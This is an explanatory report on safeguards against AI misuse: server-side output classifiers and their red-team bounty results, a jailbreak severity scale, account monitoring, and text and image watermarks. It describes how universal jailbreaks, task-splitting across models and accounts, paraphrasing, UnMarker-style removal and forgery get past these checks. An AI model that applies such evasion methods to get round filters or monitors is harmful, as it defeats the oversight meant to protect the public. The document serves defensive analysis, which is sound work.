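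A developer can't fix an open model after releasing it, and carefully filtering out dangerous knowledge achieves little if an equally capable unfiltered model is available. That unfiltered model may be the developer's own previous one.

Filtering helps most against projects that need many answers, as long as nobody has restored the knowledge. A user can easily supply one missing fact in a prompt, but finding hundreds takes a lot of searching by someone who knows what to search for. A restored copy of the model removes this difficulty because it will answer any number of questions.

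In the cost model, filtering mainly raises F, the one-time cost of the break. If the texts cost $20,000 to assemble and computing adds a few hundred dollars, the total is more than four times what Anthropic spent to remove GLM-5.3's refusals. The work also requires expertise that money doesn't always buy. If a thousand people download the result, the cost is about $20 per person.

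## Which output filters keep working, and what can a small open model do to them?

Unlike unlearning and data filtering, which change the knowledge stored in a model, an output filter leaves the model unchanged, so it protects only while every request and answer has to pass through it.

In August 2022, the start-up Stability AI and its partners released Stable Diffusion, an image generator with open weights that came with such a filter. A second program compared each finished picture with a list of sexual concepts and blacked out any picture that matched one too closely. Both programs ran on the user's own computer, and users could leave out the second one. This was even easier than removing refusals from a language model because it needed no change to the weights, and it didn't affect the quality of the pictures.

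A filter on the developer's server is much harder to avoid. Customers can send requests and read the replies, but they can't access the filter itself. If a customer finds a way past it, the developer can fix it for everyone at once.

### What happens to a request

Anthropic uses server-side filters, which it calls classifiers, on Fable 5, a closed model it released on 9 June 2026. Its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), explains most of the process.

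Suppose a customer asks Fable 5 for a program that breaks into a company's network. The request reaches Anthropic's server attached to the customer's account. A smaller AI model acts as a filter and scores the request for signs of a cyberattack or of dangerous biology or chemistry. It also checks for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. If the score is above a set threshold, the server passes the request to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of Fable 5, and tells the customer.

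If the request gets through, Fable 5 starts to write, and the filters check the answer too. Anthropic keeps the whole exchange for 30 days so that its staff can look for patterns of misuse that no single exchange would reveal.

Handing a request to a weaker model instead of refusing it gives honest customers a usable reply when the filter misjudges them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, so misusers gain little from its answers. Because mistakes inconvenience customers less, Anthropic could set the threshold low and catch more high-risk requests. The filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, though the company admitted to Fortune (2026) that they would block some harmless requests at first.

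### Three thousand hours of attack

Anthropic described its earlier work on these filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers began with a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English about what to allow and what to block. For example, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model wrote many example requests and answers to fit the rules, and the researchers had these translated, reworded and disguised in the style of known jailbreaks. They then trained one filter to judge requests and another to judge answers. After each new token, the answer filter estimates how likely the whole answer is to turn out harmful, and cuts it off if the estimate gets too high. To cover a new danger, the developer can add a rule, generate new examples and retrain the filters.

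To test a prototype, the researchers invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 actively took part over two months. Each participant received ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got answers to all ten. An answer counted if it had at least half as much detail as the same model gave without safeguards. Together, the participants spent between 3,200 and 7,400 hours on the attacks, and none of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions. When the researchers required full detail, the most successful participant had answers to only six questions, even after combining several jailbreaks.

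The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a less cautious version and tested it with automated attacks. Anthropic's summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 86% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks worked on the model without filters and 4.4% worked with them. This version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The thousands of hours of human attacks were on the prototype, so they don't show how well the version with the 0.38% figure resists human attackers.

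Refusal rates also vary widely between subjects, which an average doesn't show. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) tested a demonstration version of the filters with harmless questions about making organic chemicals, and it refused 99.92% of them. Refusals at that rate would make the service almost useless to a chemist, though most customers would never notice them.

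In February 2025 Anthropic put a filtered model online for a week and invited the public to attack it. The challenge had eight levels, each with one forbidden question, and for five days nobody passed them all. Then four people did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimated that the 339 people who passed at least one level together spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge.

The conditions favoured the attackers. They learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone misusing a real service could find out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week. In deployment, it could have investigated accounts that kept setting off the filters, and retrained the filters when somebody got through. But a criminal group might have more than a week, and the result shows that a universal jailbreak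 existed.

Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a weapons project has many steps. In a simplified version of their model, a novice has a 60% chance of getting a fully detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers for a ten-step project is 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes this protection, because a trick that works at one step will probably work at the others. The calculation also assumes that the novice cannot get the missing answers elsewhere.

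### A cheaper filter

The successor had to use less compute without becoming easier to get past. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first replaced the two separate filters with an "exchange" filter that judges each answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless on its own. This worked better but took 50% more compute to run.

They then put a much cheaper check in front of it. This check, called a "probe", uses the model's internal activity, which the model has to calculate anyway. It multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score for how harmful the exchange seems. For one of Google's open-weight Gemma models, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would take about 377,000 operations per token, against roughly 8 billion for a small separate filter. The probe checks everything and sends only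 suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of the traffic, to the larger filter. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × filter score

The combination caught more jailbreaks than either part alone because the probe and the filter tend to make different mistakes.

Paid testers attacked four versions, each with eight forbidden questions. A bypass counted as "serious" if it got answers with at least half the normal detail on more than five of the eight questions.

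| System | Attack attempts | Serious bypasses | Bypasses that worked on all eight questions | Ordinary traffic refused | Running cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange filter | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small exchange filter, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then an exchange filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

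The clearest result is the fall in running cost. The first system adds almost a quarter to the cost of every answer, and a company under commercial pressure might drop a safeguard that expensive. The last system costs about a thirtieth as much as the first.

The improvement in refusals is smaller than it looks in the paper's summary, which compares a refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. When Cunningham and colleagues ran the older design themselves, its rate was 0.073%. These figures include correct refusals, so the share of customers wrongly refused must be lower.

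It is harder to say how much more secure the last system is. Testers attacked it for about 1,736 hours, but they made fewer attempts than on any of the other three. If it were no better than the first system, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 serious bypasses on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The four systems also protected different models, and the questions and rewards changed over time. Results also depend heavily on who is attacking. The paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the third system, but according to a footnote, experts outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

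Tests of Fable 5's filters had similar results. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours on a bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic thinks universal jailbreaks are probably impossible to rule out. It says it aims to make them so slow and expensive to find that it can detect an attacker before the attack spreads.

### Grading and repairing a bypass

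Fable 5's filters first failed publicly within three days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software flaws that the filters should have stopped it from discussing. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. On 12 June, after learning of this, the US government placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic took it offline for everyone. By 30 June the company had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government had lifted the controls.

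Anthropic's repair took under three weeks and covered every customer, unlike the revocation of a leaked Blu-ray key. The 99% figure applies to the technique in the Amazon report, and a new technique might succeed more often. The new filter also interrupted honest customers' ordinary coding and debugging more often.

Anthropic classed the bypass as minor because it found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. The company's filters deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. In its view, the Amazon technique got only requests within that margin past the filters. The margin was wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

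The dispute exposed the lack of an agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic then published a draft scale for cyberattacks, which it had been working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It begins by sorting requests into four classes:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses, such as developing an exploit, are routine in professional security tests but dangerous in the wrong hands. Fable 5's filters were meant to block these as well as the prohibited uses.
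- Low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other tools already find, mostly help defenders. The filters blocked many of them as part of the safety margin.
- Benign uses, such as fixing a known flaw, were meant to get through.

Reviewers score a reported jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily somebody else could get hold of it. The total score sets a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new automatically gets CJS-0. Reviewers may raise the level afterwards, for instance if a narrow jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it.

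The scale fits the cost model well. When a jailbreak is easy to obtain, the effort of finding it is spread across many users, and when it is easy to apply, each user has little more to do. A single success rate doesn't measure how easy a jailbreak is to obtain or apply.

Because jailbreaks are graded by comparison with existing tools, a jailbreak's grade depends on when it is graded. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before then would have been severe, but today it would score zero because every security scanner detects the flaw. This is a sensible way to decide which fault to fix first, but a poor measure of the overall danger. If open-weight models learn to do what Fable 5's filters block, jailbreaks of Fable 5 will get lower grades even as attackers become more capable.

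Anthropic also benefits when jailbreaks of its own product get low grades. SecurityWeek reported that a well-known hacker claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards soon after launch, and that the company denied this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. A shared scale would help settle such disputes only if someone other than the developer can check the scores. Anthropic has said it will share significant jailbreaks and its fixes with the US government for independent testing.

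### What a weak model can add

A small open-weight model can make the output filter less relevant by doing the part of a job that the guarded model refuses, but it cannot break into the server and switch the filter off.

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that a weak open-weight model and a guarded closed model together succeeded at one harmful programming task 43% of the time, although neither exceeded about 3% alone. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that harmless-looking answers from a guarded model could close about 40% of the gap in ability between an open-weight model and an unrestricted leading model on a set of chemical weapons tasks.

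The filter didn't have to misapply its own rules in either case. It checks whether a request or answer is dangerous, and these answers weren't dangerous by themselves. The harm depended on what the user did with them later, on another computer. A stricter filter would catch some of these answers, but only by also refusing many ordinary science and programming requests.

The same difficulty arises without a second model. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) mentions people who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. Each cover letter and practice interview answer was something honest applicants ask for every day. The paper also mentions the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. One of his questions to ChatGPT was whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, which no filter could reasonably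 have blocked.

Both studies of combined models have limits. Jones and colleagues used models from 2023 and 2024 and had another AI model judge whether the code worked. Kaunismaa and colleagues compared written instructions without making any chemicals. They found that the guarded model's safeguards still reduced the effect by about a third, but that the effect grew as the guarded models became more capable. So a developer could improve its filters every year and still see its models contribute more to misuse elsewhere.

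### Watching accounts

A developer can't spot a plan spread over many exchanges by checking each one alone, but it can look at everything an account has asked. Brown and colleagues tested a simple method in which a filter scores each request as it arrives and the system keeps the account's 30 most suspicious requests. A second model reads these together and decides whether they amount to misuse. Keeping the most suspicious requests works better than keeping the most recent ones, because a long run of ordinary questions doesn't push the suspicious ones out.

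A detector's score is how often it rated a randomly chosen misuser higher than a randomly chosen ordinary user. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1. On misuse split into harmless-looking requests, a widely used filter scored 0.60 when it judged each request separately, and 0.76 after training on similar examples. Judging whole accounts instead raised this only to 0.79. With a larger model, the same change raised the score from 0.71 to 0.86.

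That is a real improvement, but it wouldn't be enough to ban people automatically. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100 are planning something serious, and its detector catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging only 1% of everyone else, which is better than a score of 0.86 would normally allow. The detector would flag 80 misusers and about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts would belong to a misuser, and somebody would have to review them all. The experiment also used artificial accounts assembled from test questions, and real customers are more varied. Detection got worse as harmful requests made up a smaller share of an account's activity.

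Monitoring also depends on each person keeping to one account. Someone who can open new accounts can start each one with a clean history or divide a project among them. Identity checks make this harder. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that developers vet users before giving them advanced scientific help, or adopt "know your customer" rules like those banks use, but they don't expect either to work perfectly. Someone with a real name, a clean record and a job in a laboratory may pass these checks and still misuse the model.

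Even with perfect identification, the developer would know only what happens on its own service. If someone runs half of a project on an open-weight model at home, the developer sees only a customer who asks a lot of chemistry questions, as a student might. Anthropic's distillation filter may help against people who want to train another model, because they have to collect many answers. Someone who needs only a handful would be much harder to notice.

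### The price in privacy and access

To monitor accounts, a company has to keep what people write. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring that all traffic on its most capable models be stored for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and from people who use the models through other companies' platforms. It said it would not train models on this data, would log every time an employee looked at it, and would delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Customers have to trust the company to keep these promises, and a store of confidential requests is a target for theft.

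*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent testers could not fully evaluate the model, partly because some would not send their private test questions to a service that kept them. The hand-overs also made testing harder, because testers couldn't readily tell whether Fable 5 or Opus 4.8 had answered. Outside testing is one of the few ways to check a developer's claims, so it matters if the safeguards hinder it.

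Biologists lost the most access. At launch, Fable 5 passed almost every biology question to a weaker model. On 7 August, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it, which cut the number of questions passed on by about 85% (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). People could now ask Fable 5 about their lab results or a biology lesson. Questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to a weaker model, so Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic said it intended to close this gap by giving vetted researchers fuller access.

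Anthropic defends the original block by saying that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. A critic quoted in Fortune (2026) argues more broadly that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific progress and is bad for humanity overall. How much is lost depends on how good the weaker model is and how quickly honest researchers can get approval. The August update at least shows that a developer can loosen a server-side filter as easily as tighten it.

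Identity checks would exclude more people, such as those who lack accepted documents or have good reason to ask medical or political questions anonymously. They are also less developed than the filters. The export controls of June 2026 applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody.

### Filters and the six tests

Most of the answers in this section depend on who controls the filter. If it comes with open weights, the user can remove it with hardly any skill, and no developer can put it back. The rest of this section covers filters that run on a server.

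Developers train their own filters, so a jailbreak that works on one company's service may fail on another's. But they share the approach of judging one exchange at a time, and any filter that does this is vulnerable to misuse spread across several models.

An unskilled person can reuse a universal jailbreak once somebody posts it, just as with an altered model. The two may also cost similar amounts to find. Testers found one universal jailbreak for Cunningham and colleagues' first exchange filter, and it took 100 hours. At an invented wage of $50 an hour, that is $5,000, close to the $4,400 that Anthropic spent on removing the refusals from GLM-5.3. The $5,000 leaves out the hours of the testers who found nothing. Any number of people can share the cost of the altered GLM-5.3, but the jailbreak's cost is shared only by those who use it before the developer repairs the filter. The jailbreak's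 users also risk losing their accounts.

Fixing an output filter does not affect answers that users have already received. A customer who has used a guarded model's answers to improve an open-weight model can share the improved model as a file, and it will keep working even after the guarded model's developer has closed the customer's account and retrained every filter.

Someone who can get the same help from an unguarded open-weight model has no reason to spend 100 hours jailbreaking a filtered one, so the filter matters only for tasks that unguarded models can't yet do.

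For such tasks, server-side filters work best when the misuser needs many dangerous answers from the guarded model, because each request is another chance to get caught. They protect less against someone who needs one piece of attack software, since one filter failure can be enough. They protect least against someone who needs only harmless answers from the guarded model and can use another model for the rest.

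## Do watermarks survive removal tools and generators that never add them?

Refusals, data filtering and output filters aim to stop a model from producing harmful content, while a watermark only helps people recognise content as AI-generated afterwards. Some people remove watermarks. Others forge them on content that no model made, so a positive result means little. Someone who wants unmarked content can also use a generator that never adds a watermark.

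### How a text watermark works

Before writing each token, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary, and it is likelier to pick those with high scores. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, showed how to hide a signal in these choices:

1. A program combines the token just written with a secret key to get a random-looking number.
2. It uses this number to split the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list.
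3. It adds a small bonus to the score of every green token.
4. The model picks the next token as usual, and the program makes a new split for the one after that.

Readers notice nothing because the favoured words keep changing. Someone with the key can recreate all the lists and count the green tokens, without running the model. The detector then calculates how surprising the count is:

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

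Here T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The numerator is how many more green tokens there are than chance would give, and the denominator is how much the green count typically varies by chance.

If half the vocabulary is green and each word counts as one token, a 200-word passage would have about 100 green words by chance, and the denominator of z is √50, or about 7.07. If the passage has 150 green words, z is 50/7.07, or about 7.1. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which unmarked text should cross only about three times in 100,000. If a small model then rewrites the passage and the count falls to 112, z drops to about 1.7 and the detector finds no watermark. Lowering the threshold to 1.7 would catch the rewritten passage, but it would also flag about one in 22 passages written by humans.

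In a test, the detector caught 98.4% of 500 passages, each 200 tokens long. In most of the passages it missed, each word was almost completely predictable from the words before it. After "Barack", a model will write "Obama" whether or not the watermark favours that word. Computer code and memorised quotations are hard to mark for the same reason.

The figure of three in 100,000 is also a little too low. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name many times contains many green words by chance. Counting each pair of words only once prevents this, but *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the z-score still produces more false alarms than the formula predicts. Even if the formula were exact, a university system that checked 100,000 honest essays would wrongly accuse about three students.

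A few edits don't remove the mark. Suppose all 1,000 words of a text are green, and someone who knows the lists changes 200 of them. Each change can turn two words red, because it also alters the split for the next word. That leaves 600 green words and a z-score of 6.3, still well above the threshold. Removing the mark by hand takes a lot of rewriting, but a small language model can do it instead.

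### Rewriting by a small model

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had language models repeatedly reword watermarked news articles of about 300 tokens. With the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts, the share of watermarked articles it caught fell from 99.3% to 9.7%. The rewording models had 7 billion and 11 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer. Rewording takes little knowledge of the subject, because a more capable model has already written the article. A misuser can therefore get text from the best watermarked service available and reword it at home to evade detection.

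Rewording makes text somewhat less accurate. Human raters judged that 70% of the passages from one model and 83% from the other kept the content well, and they liked the grammar of nearly 90%. In one published example, the original article said Ireland's under-19 women's team had beaten Bulgaria and Greece. After three rounds of rewording, it said Northern Ireland's team had beaten Spain and Scotland. Such errors might not matter to a spammer, but they would ruin a technical report.

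Google's SynthID-Text, a watermark for commercial use, works by adjusting word choices. Omidi, Dong and Wang report in *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack* that they could break it completely without access to its inner workings.

A platform could try to catch reworded text with a detector that looks for machine-like style and needs no watermark. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested nine of these detectors and found that rewording is less effective against most of them than it once was, because the rewording model adds its own recognisable style. At a fixed threshold, all nine still caught fewer machine-written texts after rewording. Trivial changes to individual characters were more effective than rewording and cut one detector's catch rate to zero.

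### What theory rules out

Sadasivan and colleagues also proved a limit on every possible detector. It depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of texts. It is 0 if they write identically and 1 if they never produce the same text. Detectors get the same kind of score as the account monitors, namely how often they rate a random machine text above a random human one. The limit is

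best possible score ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

At any threshold, the share of machine texts a detector catches can be at most TV higher than the share of human texts it wrongly flags. Averaging this over all thresholds gives the formula. If TV is 0.2, no detector can score above 0.68, and one that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of machine texts. If TV falls to zero, no detector can do better than chance.

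The argument then assumes that better models write more like people. Sadasivan and colleagues found signs of this in small experiments, where the estimated distance between human and model text was smaller for larger models, but nobody can measure that distance for full-length texts.

The limit is mainly a problem for detectors of unmarked text. A watermark makes machine text different from human text, so TV can be close to 1 and the formula allows almost perfect detection. Rewording can make the limit matter again. If a model rewords a passage just as people would, a detector must either miss the machine's versions or flag the human ones as well. The theorem doesn't show that any existing model rewords this naturally, and *Attacking Only Half the Data* found a recognisable style that suggests some do not.

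A detector with many samples can also get around the limit. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) recounts a proof by Chakraborty and colleagues that detection gets easier as the number of samples grows. For example, if a detector classifies single posts correctly 60% of the time, its majority verdict on 101 independent posts from one account will be correct about 98% of the time. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that sentences in one document are not independent, and that a teacher can hardly ask a student for several more essays. The result could therefore help a platform investigating a busy spam account much more than it helps a teacher.

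Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, dealt with watermarks directly. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without making the content noticeably worse. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible if the attacker can do two things:

- judge whether a piece of content is as good as the original
- make small random changes that have a fair chance of preserving quality and that, when repeated, lead fairly quickly from one good answer to any other.

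The attacker keeps making small changes to the text and discards any that lower its quality. After enough changes, the text is effectively a random choice from all the good answers to the request. Only a small share of those answers can be marked, since otherwise the detector would flag many texts that people wrote, so the final text is probably unmarked. The attacker doesn't need the key or even need to know which watermark the developer used.

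Someone removing a watermark from text has to preserve its quality but not its meaning. A student who wants to cheat, for example, needs an essay that would get the same grade, and many different essays would. When a request has only one right answer, there is no room for small changes or for a watermark, because both require several good answers to choose from.

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three watermarks in text from Llama 2. Average z-scores fell from 6.2 to 1.6, from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7. GPT-4 rated the originals only slightly better than the altered texts, though this comparison excluded failed attacks.

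Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested whether the two assumptions hold in practice. Even after as many as 1,000 changes, a language model could identify which of two starting texts an altered text came from in all 4,555 trials. The best automatic quality judge matched human judgments only 77% of the time. The attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time, but this success rate fell to about 10% when people checked that the text's quality had survived.

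This is a good reply to the claim that removal is always easy, but it doesn't refute the theorem. It is less reassuring about actual misuse. A text can lose its watermark and still keep the original's plot, which reveals where it came from. The 10% figure also includes only texts as good as the original, but a spammer would accept worse. Zhang and colleagues expected automatic judges to improve along with the models, which would make their first assumption more realistic every year.

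Harel-Canada and colleagues also point out that attackers have reason to remove a watermark only if their own model is much weaker than the watermarked one. Anyone with an equally good unmarked model can ignore the marked text and generate new text instead.

### Marks in pictures and signed labels

Some programs add a watermark to finished images. Some developers instead fine-tune the generator so that every image it makes contains the watermark, or hide the watermark in the random noise from which many generators start. SynthID, Google DeepMind's family of watermarks, covers images, video, sound and text. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining SynthID* that SynthID watermarks should remain detectable after someone crops, compresses or screenshots a file.

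The C2PA (Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity) standard uses signed metadata, a record attached to a file that can include which program made the file and how someone edited it. The maker signs the record with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that neither the record nor the picture has changed since. Forging a record without the private key is hard, but removing one is easy because it is stored alongside the picture, and a screenshot leaves it behind. gen-ai.news' *TIME has named Google SynthID one of the Best Inventions of 2026* (2026) contrasts this with watermarks, which are part of the content. The two methods therefore complement each other, and OpenAI puts both on its images.

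### What UnMarker did to seven schemes

UnMarker is a free tool that University of Waterloo researchers presented at a security conference in 2025. It needs no key, no access to the detector and no knowledge of how the watermark works. *UnMarker* (2024) reports tests on 100 images for each of seven watermarks. Before the attack, every detector identified all of its marked images.

| Watermark | Still detected after an earlier kind of attack | Still detected after UnMarker |
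|---|---|---|
| Yu1 | 8% | 31% |
| Yu2 | 3% | 0% |
| HiDDeN | 0% | 0% |
| PTW | 16% | 11% |
| StableSignature | 0% | 4% |
| StegaStamp | 95% | 43% |
| TRW (Tree-Ring) | 79% | 40% |

Five of the schemes were already weak, and cropping the picture was enough to defeat Yu2. The new result was the damage to StegaStamp and Tree-Ring, which change the broad structure of an image and had mostly survived earlier attacks.

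The researchers count a watermark as defeated if the detector catches fewer than half of the altered images, since guessing would catch half. This threshold is a bit misleading because the detectors had false-alarm rates of only 1% or 2%. Among 1,000 altered fakes and 1,000 real photographs, the StegaStamp detector would flag about 430 fakes and at most about ten photographs, whereas someone tossing a coin would flag about 500 of each. A positive result from the weakened detector is therefore still strong evidence that an image is fake, though a newspaper could conclude very little from a negative one.

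UnMarker takes up to five minutes per image on a data-centre chip. At the paper's rental price of $32.77 an hour, that costs at most $2.73. The researchers found the changes hard to see, but *DeMark* (2026), which presents a rival attack, describes a noticeable loss of quality.

Removing a watermark may not require a special tool. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that general image models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, can also do it. Against the Tree-Ring watermark, GPT-4o did better than UnMarker when neither cropped the image. With cropping, UnMarker did much better, and the detector still found the watermark in 18% of its images, compared with 56% of GPT-4o's.

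SynthID was not among the seven watermarks in the paper. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* states that UnMarker worked more than half the time on various systems, including SynthID. Andre Kassis, who led the research, gave a more exact figure in an interview, saying that SynthID's detection rate fell from 100% to about 21%, according to the United Nations University article *UnMarker*. This interview figure is weaker evidence than the published tables, which show how the researchers selected images and set thresholds.

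### The dispute over SynthID

In April 2026 a software developer claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID, Google's AI watermarking system. According to Weatherbed's article in The Verge, *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, the developer described how to strip the watermark from generated images and how to insert it into other pictures. Weatherbed concluded that the system had "kind of, but not really" been reverse-engineered, and Google said the claim was untrue.

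The developer's two claims need different evidence. To show that the method can remove the watermark, the developer would have to alter many marked images chosen by somebody else, without obvious damage, so that Google's own detector no longer found the mark. To show that it can insert the watermark, the developer would have to add the mark to photographs that no AI had touched and have the detector find it. A few successes would show that the method sometimes works, but not that the developer had worked out the system. Google's denial doesn't settle the matter either, because the company benefits when people trust the watermark.

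Outsiders have been better able to check such claims since Google opened its detector to the public on 7 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, notes that Google bars bulk queries, which makes a large test slow. This restriction also hampers attackers, who could otherwise easily use the detector to find out which of their alterations work.

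### Forged marks

If the developer's claim about insertion were correct, insertion might be more worrying than removal. Someone could add an AI watermark to a real photograph of a politician taking a bribe, and the politician could then call the photograph a fake. If this happened often, people would have good reason to ignore a detector when it finds a watermark.

Text watermarks have been forged. Sadasivan and colleagues queried a watermarked model many times, noted which pairs of consecutive words it favoured, and used them to write human texts that looked watermarked. The detector had rated machine text above ordinary human text 99.8% of the time, but it rated machine text above the forgeries only 1.3% of the time.

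Some researchers have proposed storing everything a model writes instead of watermarking it, so that a teacher can search for a match. This is even easier to abuse, because a malicious teacher could ask the model to paraphrase an innocent student's essay, which would put a near copy in the database, and then accuse the student. In every trial of this attack, the detector wrongly flagged human writing as the model's.

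*Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein, 2026) found that adding a second watermark to an image reliably suppresses the first. The attacker needs no key and can then cite the new watermark as evidence of having made the image.

A watermark check can give the wrong result even when nobody has attacked the watermark. In July 2026, Lead Stories' *Google Gemini SynthID Detector Confuses Results Within Same Chat* reported that Google's Gemini chatbot would check the first file a user uploaded, then repeat that result for later files. Google said on 16 July that it had fixed the problem. The watermark was sound, but a journalist who relied on the chatbot could have called a real video fake.

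### One watermark for several companies

OpenAI adopted SynthID in May 2026, Nvidia uses it too, and the public detector covered four companies when it opened. Romero (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* that SynthID will work with Apple's models "soon". Google says more than 180 billion items carry the watermark, according to *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (gen-ai.news, 2026).

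A shared watermark is convenient because a newspaper can check one detector instead of four. But as with the DVD industry's shared encryption, a reliable way to remove SynthID would probably work on pictures from every company that uses it, and a good forgery of the watermark would cast doubt on all of them. Separate secret keys for each company would limit the damage from a leaked key, but they would not help against a tool like UnMarker, which doesn't use a key.

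Still, the companies might gain little by each inventing their own watermark. UnMarker weakened seven schemes without information about which scheme each picture used. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* also describes a small program that identifies the scheme from the picture alone, so an attacker can choose the best method for removing it. Invisible watermarks have to survive ordinary editing without spoiling the picture, which seems to give them similar weaknesses. So most of the risk of a common failure existed before the companies agreed on a common watermark.

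### Generators that add no mark

Voss (2026) points out in *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content* that the public detector recognises only content from Google and its partners. Open-weight generators often add no mark, and users can skip any separate program that adds one.

A watermark built into a generator's weights is not safe either. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) describes an attack in which researchers fine-tuned such a generator to add a different watermark, which overwrote the original. If someone shared the altered generator, its users would not have to remove the original watermark from each picture.

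For someone who wants to misuse AI images, using an unmarked generator is better than removing a watermark in almost every way. It doesn't damage the picture, cost extra for each image or leave a trace of the old mark. Sadasivan and colleagues noted in 2023 that a watermark can prevent misuse only if all the major text generators have one. Capable open-weight models are already on people's computers, so that condition can no longer be met.

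A clean result from a watermark detector also becomes less informative when more fakes come from generators that don't add the mark. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a newspaper checks 1,000 suspicious pictures, half of them made by AI, with a detector that makes no mistakes. If 60% of the fakes have the mark, the detector finds 300, and 200 of the 700 clean pictures are fake, or 29%. If people who make fakes move to open generators and only 20% of fakes have the mark, the detector finds 100, and 400 of the 900 clean pictures are fake, or 44%. Readers who don't know how many fakes pass the check may trust an unmarked fake more because it passed.

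### What marks can still do

Most people who generate pictures are not trying to deceive anyone and will not bother to remove an invisible watermark. Platforms can use the watermark to label these pictures automatically, and AI developers can use it to keep machine-made content out of their training data. Zhang and colleagues mention the training-data use, and consider weak watermarks worthwhile because they make cheating and misinformation less convenient.

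Watermarks also expose fakes made by careless deceivers. In 2026, a fake picture of the American senator Mitch McConnell spread online after he had been in hospital. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* describes how the picture's SynthID mark survived screenshots and reposting across platforms, and exposed it as fake. Whoever made the picture could have used a generator that adds no watermark, but evidently didn't. If a mark also records which product or account made a picture, it could help investigators trace someone who makes the same mistake.

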